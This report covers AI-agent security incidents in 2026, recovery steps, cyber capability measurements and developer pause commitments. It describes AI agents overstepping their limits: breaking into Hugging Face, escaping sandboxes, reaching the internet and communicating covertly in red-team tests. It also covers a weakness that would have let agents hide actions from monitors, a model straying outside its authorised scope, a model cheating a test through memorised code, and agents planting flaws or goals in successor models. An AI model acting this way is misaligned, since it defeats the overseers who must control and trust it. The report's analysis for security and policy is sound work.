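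The flaw often survived later improvement. The researchers took a contaminated agent from the modified third system and had it improve itself on other benchmarks. It still wrote the flaw into 28 of 30 solutions after a clean benchmark and 27 after a general security benchmark. A benchmark designed to penalise this flaw reduced the count to 8. Owners can rely on that kind of repair only if they already know what the flaw is.

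This is less severe than Thompson's attack in one respect. The bad instructions were in readable text, and the models' weights never changed, so an owner who noticed could restore the earlier version. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) argues that a tampered model is harder to inspect than a tampered compiler, because an analyst can follow a compiler's instructions step by step but can't do the same with weights. It also warns that people may dismiss planted flaws as hallucinations or bad code.

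Wheeler's exact comparison does not carry over well to models that write code. The owner can ask an unrelated model to write the same program, but the two programs will rarely be identical even if both are correct, and no general method can decide whether two different programs always behave the same. The owner can run both on the same tests and investigate any differences in their output, which is useful but proves much less than a bit-for-bit match.

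If a model generates training data, its owner could have an unrelated model produce a similar set, train a small model on each set, and compare how the two small models behave. This might reveal a habit that one of the data-generating models passes on, but only if the testers measure the right behaviour. Even if OpenAI could repeat its training run and get identical weights, the match would prove only that the run produces this model. It would not show that the model can be trusted, because the run itself rewarded the break-ins.

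Diversity is probably most useful in auditing, because a dishonest model would have to fool several unrelated auditors. Giving auditors different instructions is not enough. In one of Roesner and Kohno's systems, three AI reviewers with different prompts examined every proposed change. In the runs with one model, all three endorsed switching off the certificate check everywhere. In the run with another model, the agent flagged the problem and proposed a fix, but the reviewers only asked it to simplify the wording, and the bad instruction stayed. An auditor should come from a different developer, or at least have a separate training history, and should not run on machines that the suspect model could have reached.

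### An order for recovery

The following order draws on OpenAI's record and Wheeler's argument.

| Step | Action | Evidence needed before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop the models involved and anything else that can reach the affected systems, and revoke known stolen credentials | Independent records show no activity, and a search finds no forgotten copies |
| 2 | Save logs, storage and weights where the intruder can't alter them | The copies are readable and their checksums match |
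| 3 | Find the earliest unauthorised action and everything within reach since then | Separate records agree on the date, and further searching finds no new systems |
| 4 | Rebuild from trusted sources, without old accounts or unnecessary functions | Files match digests from a source the intruder couldn't reach |
| 5 | Replace signing keys first, then every other secret within reach | The new systems reject the old keys and tokens |
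| 6 | Ask outside companies to remove stored files and replace exposed credentials | Those companies confirm it from their own logs |
| 7 | Attack the rebuilt system, using several unrelated models | Attempts fail by new routes as well as the known one, and the sensors record them |
| 8 | Trace every model that inherited weights, data or scores from the exposed ones, then retrain or retire it | Training records are complete, and unrelated auditors find no excess of the bad behaviour |
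| 9 | Restart a little work at a time | Each stage runs without violations before the next begins |

New secrets should go only to rebuilt machines, because an intruder still on an old machine can read those too. The owner should also start searching for affected models early, even though this step comes late in the table. An overlooked model, like the version OpenAI missed until 29 July, may attack the rebuilt systems.

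The evidence for step 8 will be the weakest. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that a full inquiry should answer, including whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Testers can try only some of those circumstances. Even 30,000 independent test runs without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, only that the violation rate is below about one in 10,000. OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents in July, so a model that passed such a test could still produce several violations in an exercise of that size. METR found that one agent set up the main message board in July and more than 50 others joined within a few hours.

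## How fast attack capability and defensive work are moving

Tests on a rebuilt system show only how well it resists attacks by today's models. Hardening and recovery can take months or years, and stronger models come out during that time. Researchers have measured progress in attack capability fairly carefully, but they know much less about progress in defence.

### AISI's cyber task lengths

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models self-contained hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI then uses a model's success rates to calculate the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

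AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks how this length has grown. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it was doubling every 8 months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. METR's results for general software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

Two models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. At a 4.7-month doubling, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview, released roughly half a year after Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. This comparison exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its day. AISI doesn't know whether the two models mark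 a new trend or a one-off.

The test is now too easy to settle that. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for the longest tasks. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length.

Remembering training data can inflate a model's scores on other tests. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, to find flaws planted in open-source code. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined.

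### From a planted route to a hardened network

AISI also builds ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

| Range | Design | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 planted steps across about 20 machines, roughly 20 hours' work for an expert, no defenders | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A planted route to industrial control systems, no defenders | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
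| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted route, automated protection but no security staff | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models' only instruction was to obtain the password hash of one administrator account. AISI published the results on 1 December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

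The network was weaker than AISI had intended because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. The result is therefore little evidence of whether models can break in from outside. It is still strong evidence of what a model can do once inside, because the models had no passwords and nobody had set up a route for them.

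A bigger limitation is that nobody was watching the network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% at evading detection, where Sol scored 51%. Astra didn't succeed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the Zero Energy result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Such a team would need to be quick, because half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs finished within 15.4 hours, while Mandiant's median dwell time, the time from intrusion to detection, is 14 days.

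### How soon open-weight models follow

Developers can restrict access to their strongest closed models, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performs about as well and comparing release dates. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

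The shorter lag comes from the self-contained tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI is less confident in the range result because it has so few ranges to test on.

In November, Wired reported an experiment by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* gives the details. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI model, achieved about 81% of the goals in two simulated attacks, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder attack, which went through one company's network to reach another's, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's achieved 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.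 These scores fit AISI's finding that open models fall further behind on longer attacks, though they don't show how many months behind they are.

Two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat five closed models at finding flaws planted in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, although a security vendor ran the test. On multi-stage attacks, GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

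GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model could solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027. Haigh expects open-weight models to have this capability sometime in 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of 2026.

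Most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). This may be partly because OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their own services and report abuse, while nobody can do the same for a model running on a criminal's own machine.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to Mythos Preview before attackers have anything similar. Within about a month, roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results up to 22 May.

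| Stage | Flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| Human experts had assessed them | 1,752 |
| The experts agreed they were real | 1,587 |
| The experts agreed they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch, but many of the reports were recent. Anthropic reports that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers have already fixed, so it would leave out the slowest cases. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

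Progress was still slow nearly five months into the project. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability information, checked Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings of all severities, but the ledger listed only 2,736, of which 202 were fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, and Garrity could not reconcile that number with the 202 in the ledger.

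His figure of 0.8% fixed is unfair to the maintainers, because Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the findings. Still, at a rate of 421 patches in five months, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the roughly 3,900 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic expected in May.

Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of assessed findings are real, because the ledger contains more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. The 245 withdrawals are 9% of the ledger, about what we would expect if Anthropic's figure were right, but most entries are still unresolved and more may turn out to be wrong. His evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high.

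Organisations that fix their own code move much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using an Anthropic tool based on a publicly available model patched over 2,100 in three weeks. Two government pilots helped identify and fix more than 1,000, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. AISI used a model to find a five-step attack that let an ordinary user of a cloud system reach other users' data. Finding it cost under £150 in tokens, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it.

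Mediafax quotes a post summarising a paper that compares 13 Glasswing companies with firms that had no access to Mythos. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than 267 Chinese technology firms, but only about 40% more than 26 large non-Chinese firms. The smaller figure is probably fairer, because Anthropic had picked big American companies. Neither figure measures how many of the flaws were fixed.

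### What curl's maintainer saw

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool that Apple and Microsoft include in their operating systems. A Mythos scan of curl reported five vulnerabilities. Garrity recounts that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. In a May post quoted on bubbles.town, Stenberg concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier also rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the data.

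Curl is only one project, and Mozilla's experience was very different. The sceptics' view is also compatible with AISI's results, which measure both how well a model finds flaws and how well it chains them into an attack. A model could be only slightly better at finding flaws but much better at using them.

Mythos's scan of curl seems to have missed some vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) later announced that the project planned to fix 22 vulnerabilities in its October release, including one of high severity. He doesn't say whether AI found them, but some were probably already in the code when Mythos scanned it.

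The maintainers were also exhausted. They refused all vulnerability reports in July to rest and catch up on other work, and Stenberg thinks this was possibly their best decision in a long while.

A fix also has to reach users. An American power company asked Stenberg's team to update an old copy of curl's library on a Windows machine. The team couldn't help, because another program had installed the file and only that program's developer could safely replace it.

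### What an 18-month project faces

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a project that takes *t* months.

| Project | Growth at an 8-month doubling | Growth at a 4.7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, the average for a Glasswing patch | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Five months, the time AISI took to build Zero Energy | 1.5 | 2.1 |
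| 18 months, a long hardening project | 4.8 | 14 |

A team that designs an 18-month project around today's models may therefore finish it facing models that handle tasks 5 or 14 times as long, depending on the growth rate. Open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, but this helps only a little. At the faster rate, the open-weight models available at the end of the project would handle tasks 5 to 8 times as long as today's best closed models can.

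These are extrapolations, and AISI stresses that its curve is not a forecast. Over five years, the faster rate would give a factor of about 7,000, which is not credible.

How much a 14-fold increase in task length raises the number of successful attacks depends on how long the targets take to break into. If a network takes ten hours of expert work to break into, a model that moves from one-hour to 14-hour tasks goes from usually failing to usually succeeding, so successful attacks could rise far more than 14-fold. A model that moves from 20-hour to 280-hour tasks could usually break into that network already, so the increase would make almost no difference there. Many intrusions don't require a long task because the attacker needs only a stolen password.

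Attackers also need a way in, a reason to attack and enough money. A longer attack gives defenders more chances to notice it, and a good alarm works regardless of how long a task the intruder can manage. Much of an 18-month security project may take effect early, for example when staff remove unnecessary internet access in the first week.

### Evidence that defence is gaining

AISI tests new models against networks that stay the same. To find out whether defence is improving, someone would have to run one unchanged model, on a fixed budget, against typical company networks every year. A falling success rate would be good evidence of progress, but nobody appears to publish results from such a test. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges, which would at least show whether models can get past them.

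It would also help to know whether defenders are running out of flaws to find. If two independent searches of the same program find *a* and *b* flaws, with *m* in common, the program contains roughly *ab*/*m* flaws. Searches that find 100 and 80 flaws with 40 in common suggest a total of about 200, so most are already known. With only four in common, the estimate is 2,000. These estimates are usually too low because both searches find the easy flaws first. Garrity found 18 Glasswing flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, so searches do overlap, but nobody seems to count the overlaps systematically.

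Glasswing's ledger records when a maintainer fixes a flaw, but not how many users install the fix. The NCSC wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours, but there is no public count of how many do.

Mandiant's dwell times, which rose in 2025, are among the few figures collected every year, but they leave out failed attacks. A rising share of failed attacks would be the most direct sign that defence is gaining, but most failures go unreported. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts got through.

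## Pauses and commitments that tie development to security

A developer whose defences can't keep up with its models can hold the models back. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies on when they would do this, and both stopped some of their work in 2026.

### How a conditional commitment works

A conditional commitment has four parts: a capability threshold, a safeguard required once a model reaches it, a consequence if the safeguard is missing, and someone who checks compliance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) contains a simple example. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. A run without monitoring should therefore not go ahead, and OpenAI itself checks compliance.

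Commitments like this are under constant pressure because safeguards cost money. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and a rival that skips it can use that computing power for research.

### OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy

OpenAI's main commitments are in its *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025), which sets two thresholds. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A "Critical" model could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and it also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

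On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability, so it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure environments. The Critical threshold did not help prevent the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet placed any model at that level.

Anthropic's promise used to be broader. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic would pause if the measures for the next level weren't ready in time. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company reasoned that some promises make sense only if other companies match them,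 because a careful developer that falls behind can do less for safety. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, but RAND's SL4, the security level meant to stop routine operations by leading state agencies, became a recommendation for the whole industry.

| Part | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High and Critical capability | Overall risk, which Anthropic assesses in Risk Reports |
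| Safeguard | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Existing safeguards stay, and SL4 is a recommendation to the industry |
| Consequence | No release at High, and no development at Critical without safeguards | The general commitment to pause is gone |
| Who checks | An internal group advises and the leadership decides | Outside reviewers examine some Risk Reports |

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argues that switching to a conditional policy was a massive change because the old one was presented as unconditional. The summary of version 2.2 supports this reading, although the full policy left Anthropic some room to relax its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. The old commitments were clear, but Anthropic could change them itself, and it did so before any of the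 summer's incidents.

External review has become somewhat stronger at Anthropic. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, took effect on 8 July and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A critical review could embarrass the company, but it would no longer require a pause that holds regardless of what rivals do.

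OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The main change so far is that OpenAI sets conditions earlier in development. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration. By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

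These reviews would have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July attack. However, OpenAI writes the evidence, reviews it and makes the decisions. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review those decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

News reports often use "slowdown" for three different measures. A pause stops some work until a condition is met. A slower pace lets the work continue, with less improvement per month. A delayed release keeps a finished model from customers while the laboratory keeps working. They protect against different risks. Delaying a release doesn't protect an outside company that an agent attacks during a test, and pausing training doesn't make the existing weights harder to steal.

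| Measure | What stopped | What continued | How long | Stated condition for resuming | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Research runs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | Runs that OpenAI had moved to a safer set-up | Varied, some still paused on 18 August | Each workload meets new security rules | None reported |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring | None reported |
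| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until 28 August | Working safeguards and more evidence of alignment | None reported |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Attack tests by AI agents | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards | None of the restart |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on other models | No end date announced | The model meets OpenAI's safety standards | None reported |
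| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Satisfactory progress on alignment and the security of weights | None reported |

No outsider publicly confirmed that the conditions had been met before any of these restarts. Anthropic had also stopped its cyber tests on 23 July.

OpenAI's August measures paused only part of its work. The two-week stop covered one stage of training for models it planned to release, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other work continued, including on customer products. The hold on the largest run was closer to a conditional commitment, because OpenAI tied it to evidence about the models' behaviour. But OpenAI didn't publish in advance how much evidence would be enough, so nobody else could tell whether the result had met the standard.

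The release of GPT-6.1 Astra was delayed. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The delay kept the model from the public but did not stop capabilities from advancing, as GPT-6.2 Astra's faster runs on the Zero Energy range showed.

### How OpenAI's September pause ended

The September pause was the broadest of the year and the best publicly documented. It began on 20 September, when a model in training used a fault in the settings for website look-ups to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this publicly until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

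The evidence for resuming came from OpenAI's own tests, in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of the repaired research systems. In statements quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network and resumed training.

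It concluded that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that take real effort, or easy ones that the monitors would notice, so the safety of the restarted training depends heavily on the monitors and on people acting on their alerts.

The available independent evidence about the monitors isn't reassuring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.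 Their review came before the pause, so it can't serve as a check on the restart.

Finding so many flaws is partly good news, since OpenAI could fix them before training resumed. A second round of attacks that found far fewer flaws in the repaired systems would be stronger evidence that the fixes worked, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

OpenAI says it has also built a "control room" that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The control room can't shorten the time before anyone gives the order, which made up much of the delay on 19 July.

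### Anthropic's delay and how much time it buys

No particular incident prompted Anthropic's delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, chief executive Dario Amodei says the company wants to hold itself to a higher standard and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues.

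Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but it looks short next to an 18-month security project, which lasts 13 times as long. By AISI's estimate, the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, stopping all progress for six weeks would make those tasks about 18% shorter than they would otherwise be, and OpenAI's 11 days would make them about 5% shorter. Both figures probably overstate the effect, because neither company stopped all its research.

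To slow development overall, the delay also has to outweigh faster progress the rest of the time. WPXI reports that METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that progresses twice as fast but stops for six weeks is ahead of its old schedule within three months.

### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

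Amodei rejects a general pause but argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks can catch up. He proposed three steps, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises: companies would admit outside evaluators, industry and democratic governments would regulate the pace together, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

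His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, came out on 30 November and turns this into five principles for a law on frontier developers:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
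- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.
- Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The fifth principle is a legally binding conditional commitment. An expert agency, possibly the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set the thresholds. Amodei gives no values for them, so we can't tell which of today's models the rule would have stopped.

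The waiting period is meant to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement. It would also help with undetected compromise, because a hidden flaw in one model would be less likely to reach the next before anyone had studied it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic is trying a voluntary version that lasts only 14 days. Mandiant's median dwell time is also 14 days, so about half of the intrusions it investigated went undetected for longer than that. OpenAI took 55 days to understand what its staff had seen in May, slightly less than the shortest waiting period Amodei wants in law.

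Anthropic presents its own steps as experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them. Amodei accepts that voluntary action isn't enough, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

Within hours of his second essay, OpenAI published a proposal by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want shared standards that require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross each set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Shared standards would let companies take precautions without losing ground to competitors. OpenAI says its own pause hurt its competitive position, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

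The proposal is weakest on measurement. OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

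### What the law already requires

The EU AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity. The European Commission can fine a provider that fails to do so, or order it to withdraw a model from the EU market. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but a voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show compliance, calls for protection against insiders and against outside attackers other than states, roughly RAND's SL3.

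California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights against theft and tampering. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This gives company policies some legal force, but a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. The law doesn't require an outside audit, and developers have to report stolen or altered weights as a critical incident only if someone is injured or killed as a result.

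Neither law requires developers to reach a set level of security before training a more capable model. For now, only the companies' own policies include that requirement.

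## Arguments for and against slowing capability growth until defences catch up

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both want rules that allow stronger models only if security improves to match. The argument for slowing capability growth in the meantime has four premises:

1. AI's ability to attack is growing faster than people can harden their systems.
2. An undetected compromise could do harm that nobody can undo.
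3. Developers would spend the time gained on defences that work.
4. They can slow down without giving the lead to less careful developers.

The first two are enough to justify spending far more on security. Holding capabilities back requires the other two as well.

### Whether attack is outrunning hardening

AISI's figures are the best support for the first premise. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 14-fold during an 18-month hardening project. Amodei thinks progress has become drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next AI. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who makes the related argument that slow human work used to leave gaps between new models that people could use to harden their infrastructure, and that automated research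 would close those gaps.

The evidence that AI progress has recently accelerated is mixed. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self improvement*, note that Anthropic's own data suggest a new, faster trend, while an independent index of AI capabilities showed no speedup as of August. But the case for slowing capability growth doesn't depend on acceleration, because a steady 4.7-month doubling is already much faster than most hardening.

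Many security practitioners think the incidents of 2026 resulted from carelessness and had little to do with the pace of capability growth. The shared credential, the unmonitored tests and the decision to let the tests continue after the June alert all fit that reading. Avoiding these failures required no new invention, and OpenAI fixed some of them within a day or two once it tried. On this view, slower progress would not have made the company more careful. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to calling the agents "rogue". In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she argues that the word confuses autonomy with a badly designed reward on a task the AI had orders and access to carry out.

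Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write AI as Normal Technology, agree with about half of this argument. They think that known methods of AI control, meaning protections outside the model, would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they deny that controlling agents is a solved problem, and expect control to keep up with stronger models only if companies invest in it. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They want standards for how AI companies govern themselves to determine how fast frontier AI advances, which is itself a kind of pacing.

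Haste can also lead developers to skip precautions. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives that new models lacked proper monitoring during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. If the employees, who spoke anonymously, are right, the release schedule was one reason for the missing precautions, but that is a better argument for changing OpenAI's schedule than for slowing the whole industry.

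The two camps are arguing about how long hardening takes relative to the time task length takes to double. Halving the speed of AI progress would cut the 14-fold growth in task length during hardening to 3.8-fold, as would finishing the hardening in nine months at full speed.

A determined company that could harden its systems twice as fast would get the same benefit without a slowdown. That pace is realistic for fixing shared passwords and loose network access, which were the main problems in July. It is much less realistic for secure buildings, vetted staff and new chip features, which a developer needs to keep a determined state from stealing its weights. The practitioners therefore have the stronger argument about containing test agents, but the first premise still looks right about theft by states.

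### Whether the harm could be permanent

The July break-in did little lasting damage, but Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, or between March and September 2027, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents this as a personal judgement without a supporting calculation, so the estimate deserves little weight, though we can check it by September 2027.

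Stolen weights are a stronger example, because nobody can make a thief give up every copy. Clymer and colleagues add that a stolen or escaped model might keep improving itself, so the worst damage could come months or years after the theft. They also describe how agents doing research inside a laboratory could plant dangerous goals in the training data of later models. The developer might have no clean model to go back to by the time anyone noticed.

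Kapoor and Narayanan are less worried because they expect harm to grow gradually. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and even this limited damage caused a fierce public reaction. If small incidents reliably come before large ones, society has warning and time to respond. Fist and Khan argue more narrowly that defenders can use a new model to patch software before attackers get the same ability. They think biology is more dangerous because nobody can patch people against a new virus in the same way.

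Relying on warnings is risky because we only know about the agents that left traces, and a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI needed 55 days to understand behaviour that its own staff had seen in May. A gradual increase in skill can also produce a sudden increase in harm. The agents copied four private code repositories from Hugging Face. Copying a set of secret model weights might take only slightly more skill, but the consequences could be far worse.

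The second premise therefore holds for stolen weights and for tampering that passes from one model to the next. It is weaker for most other compromises, where restoring a clean backup and changing passwords repairs much of the damage.

### What developers would do with the time

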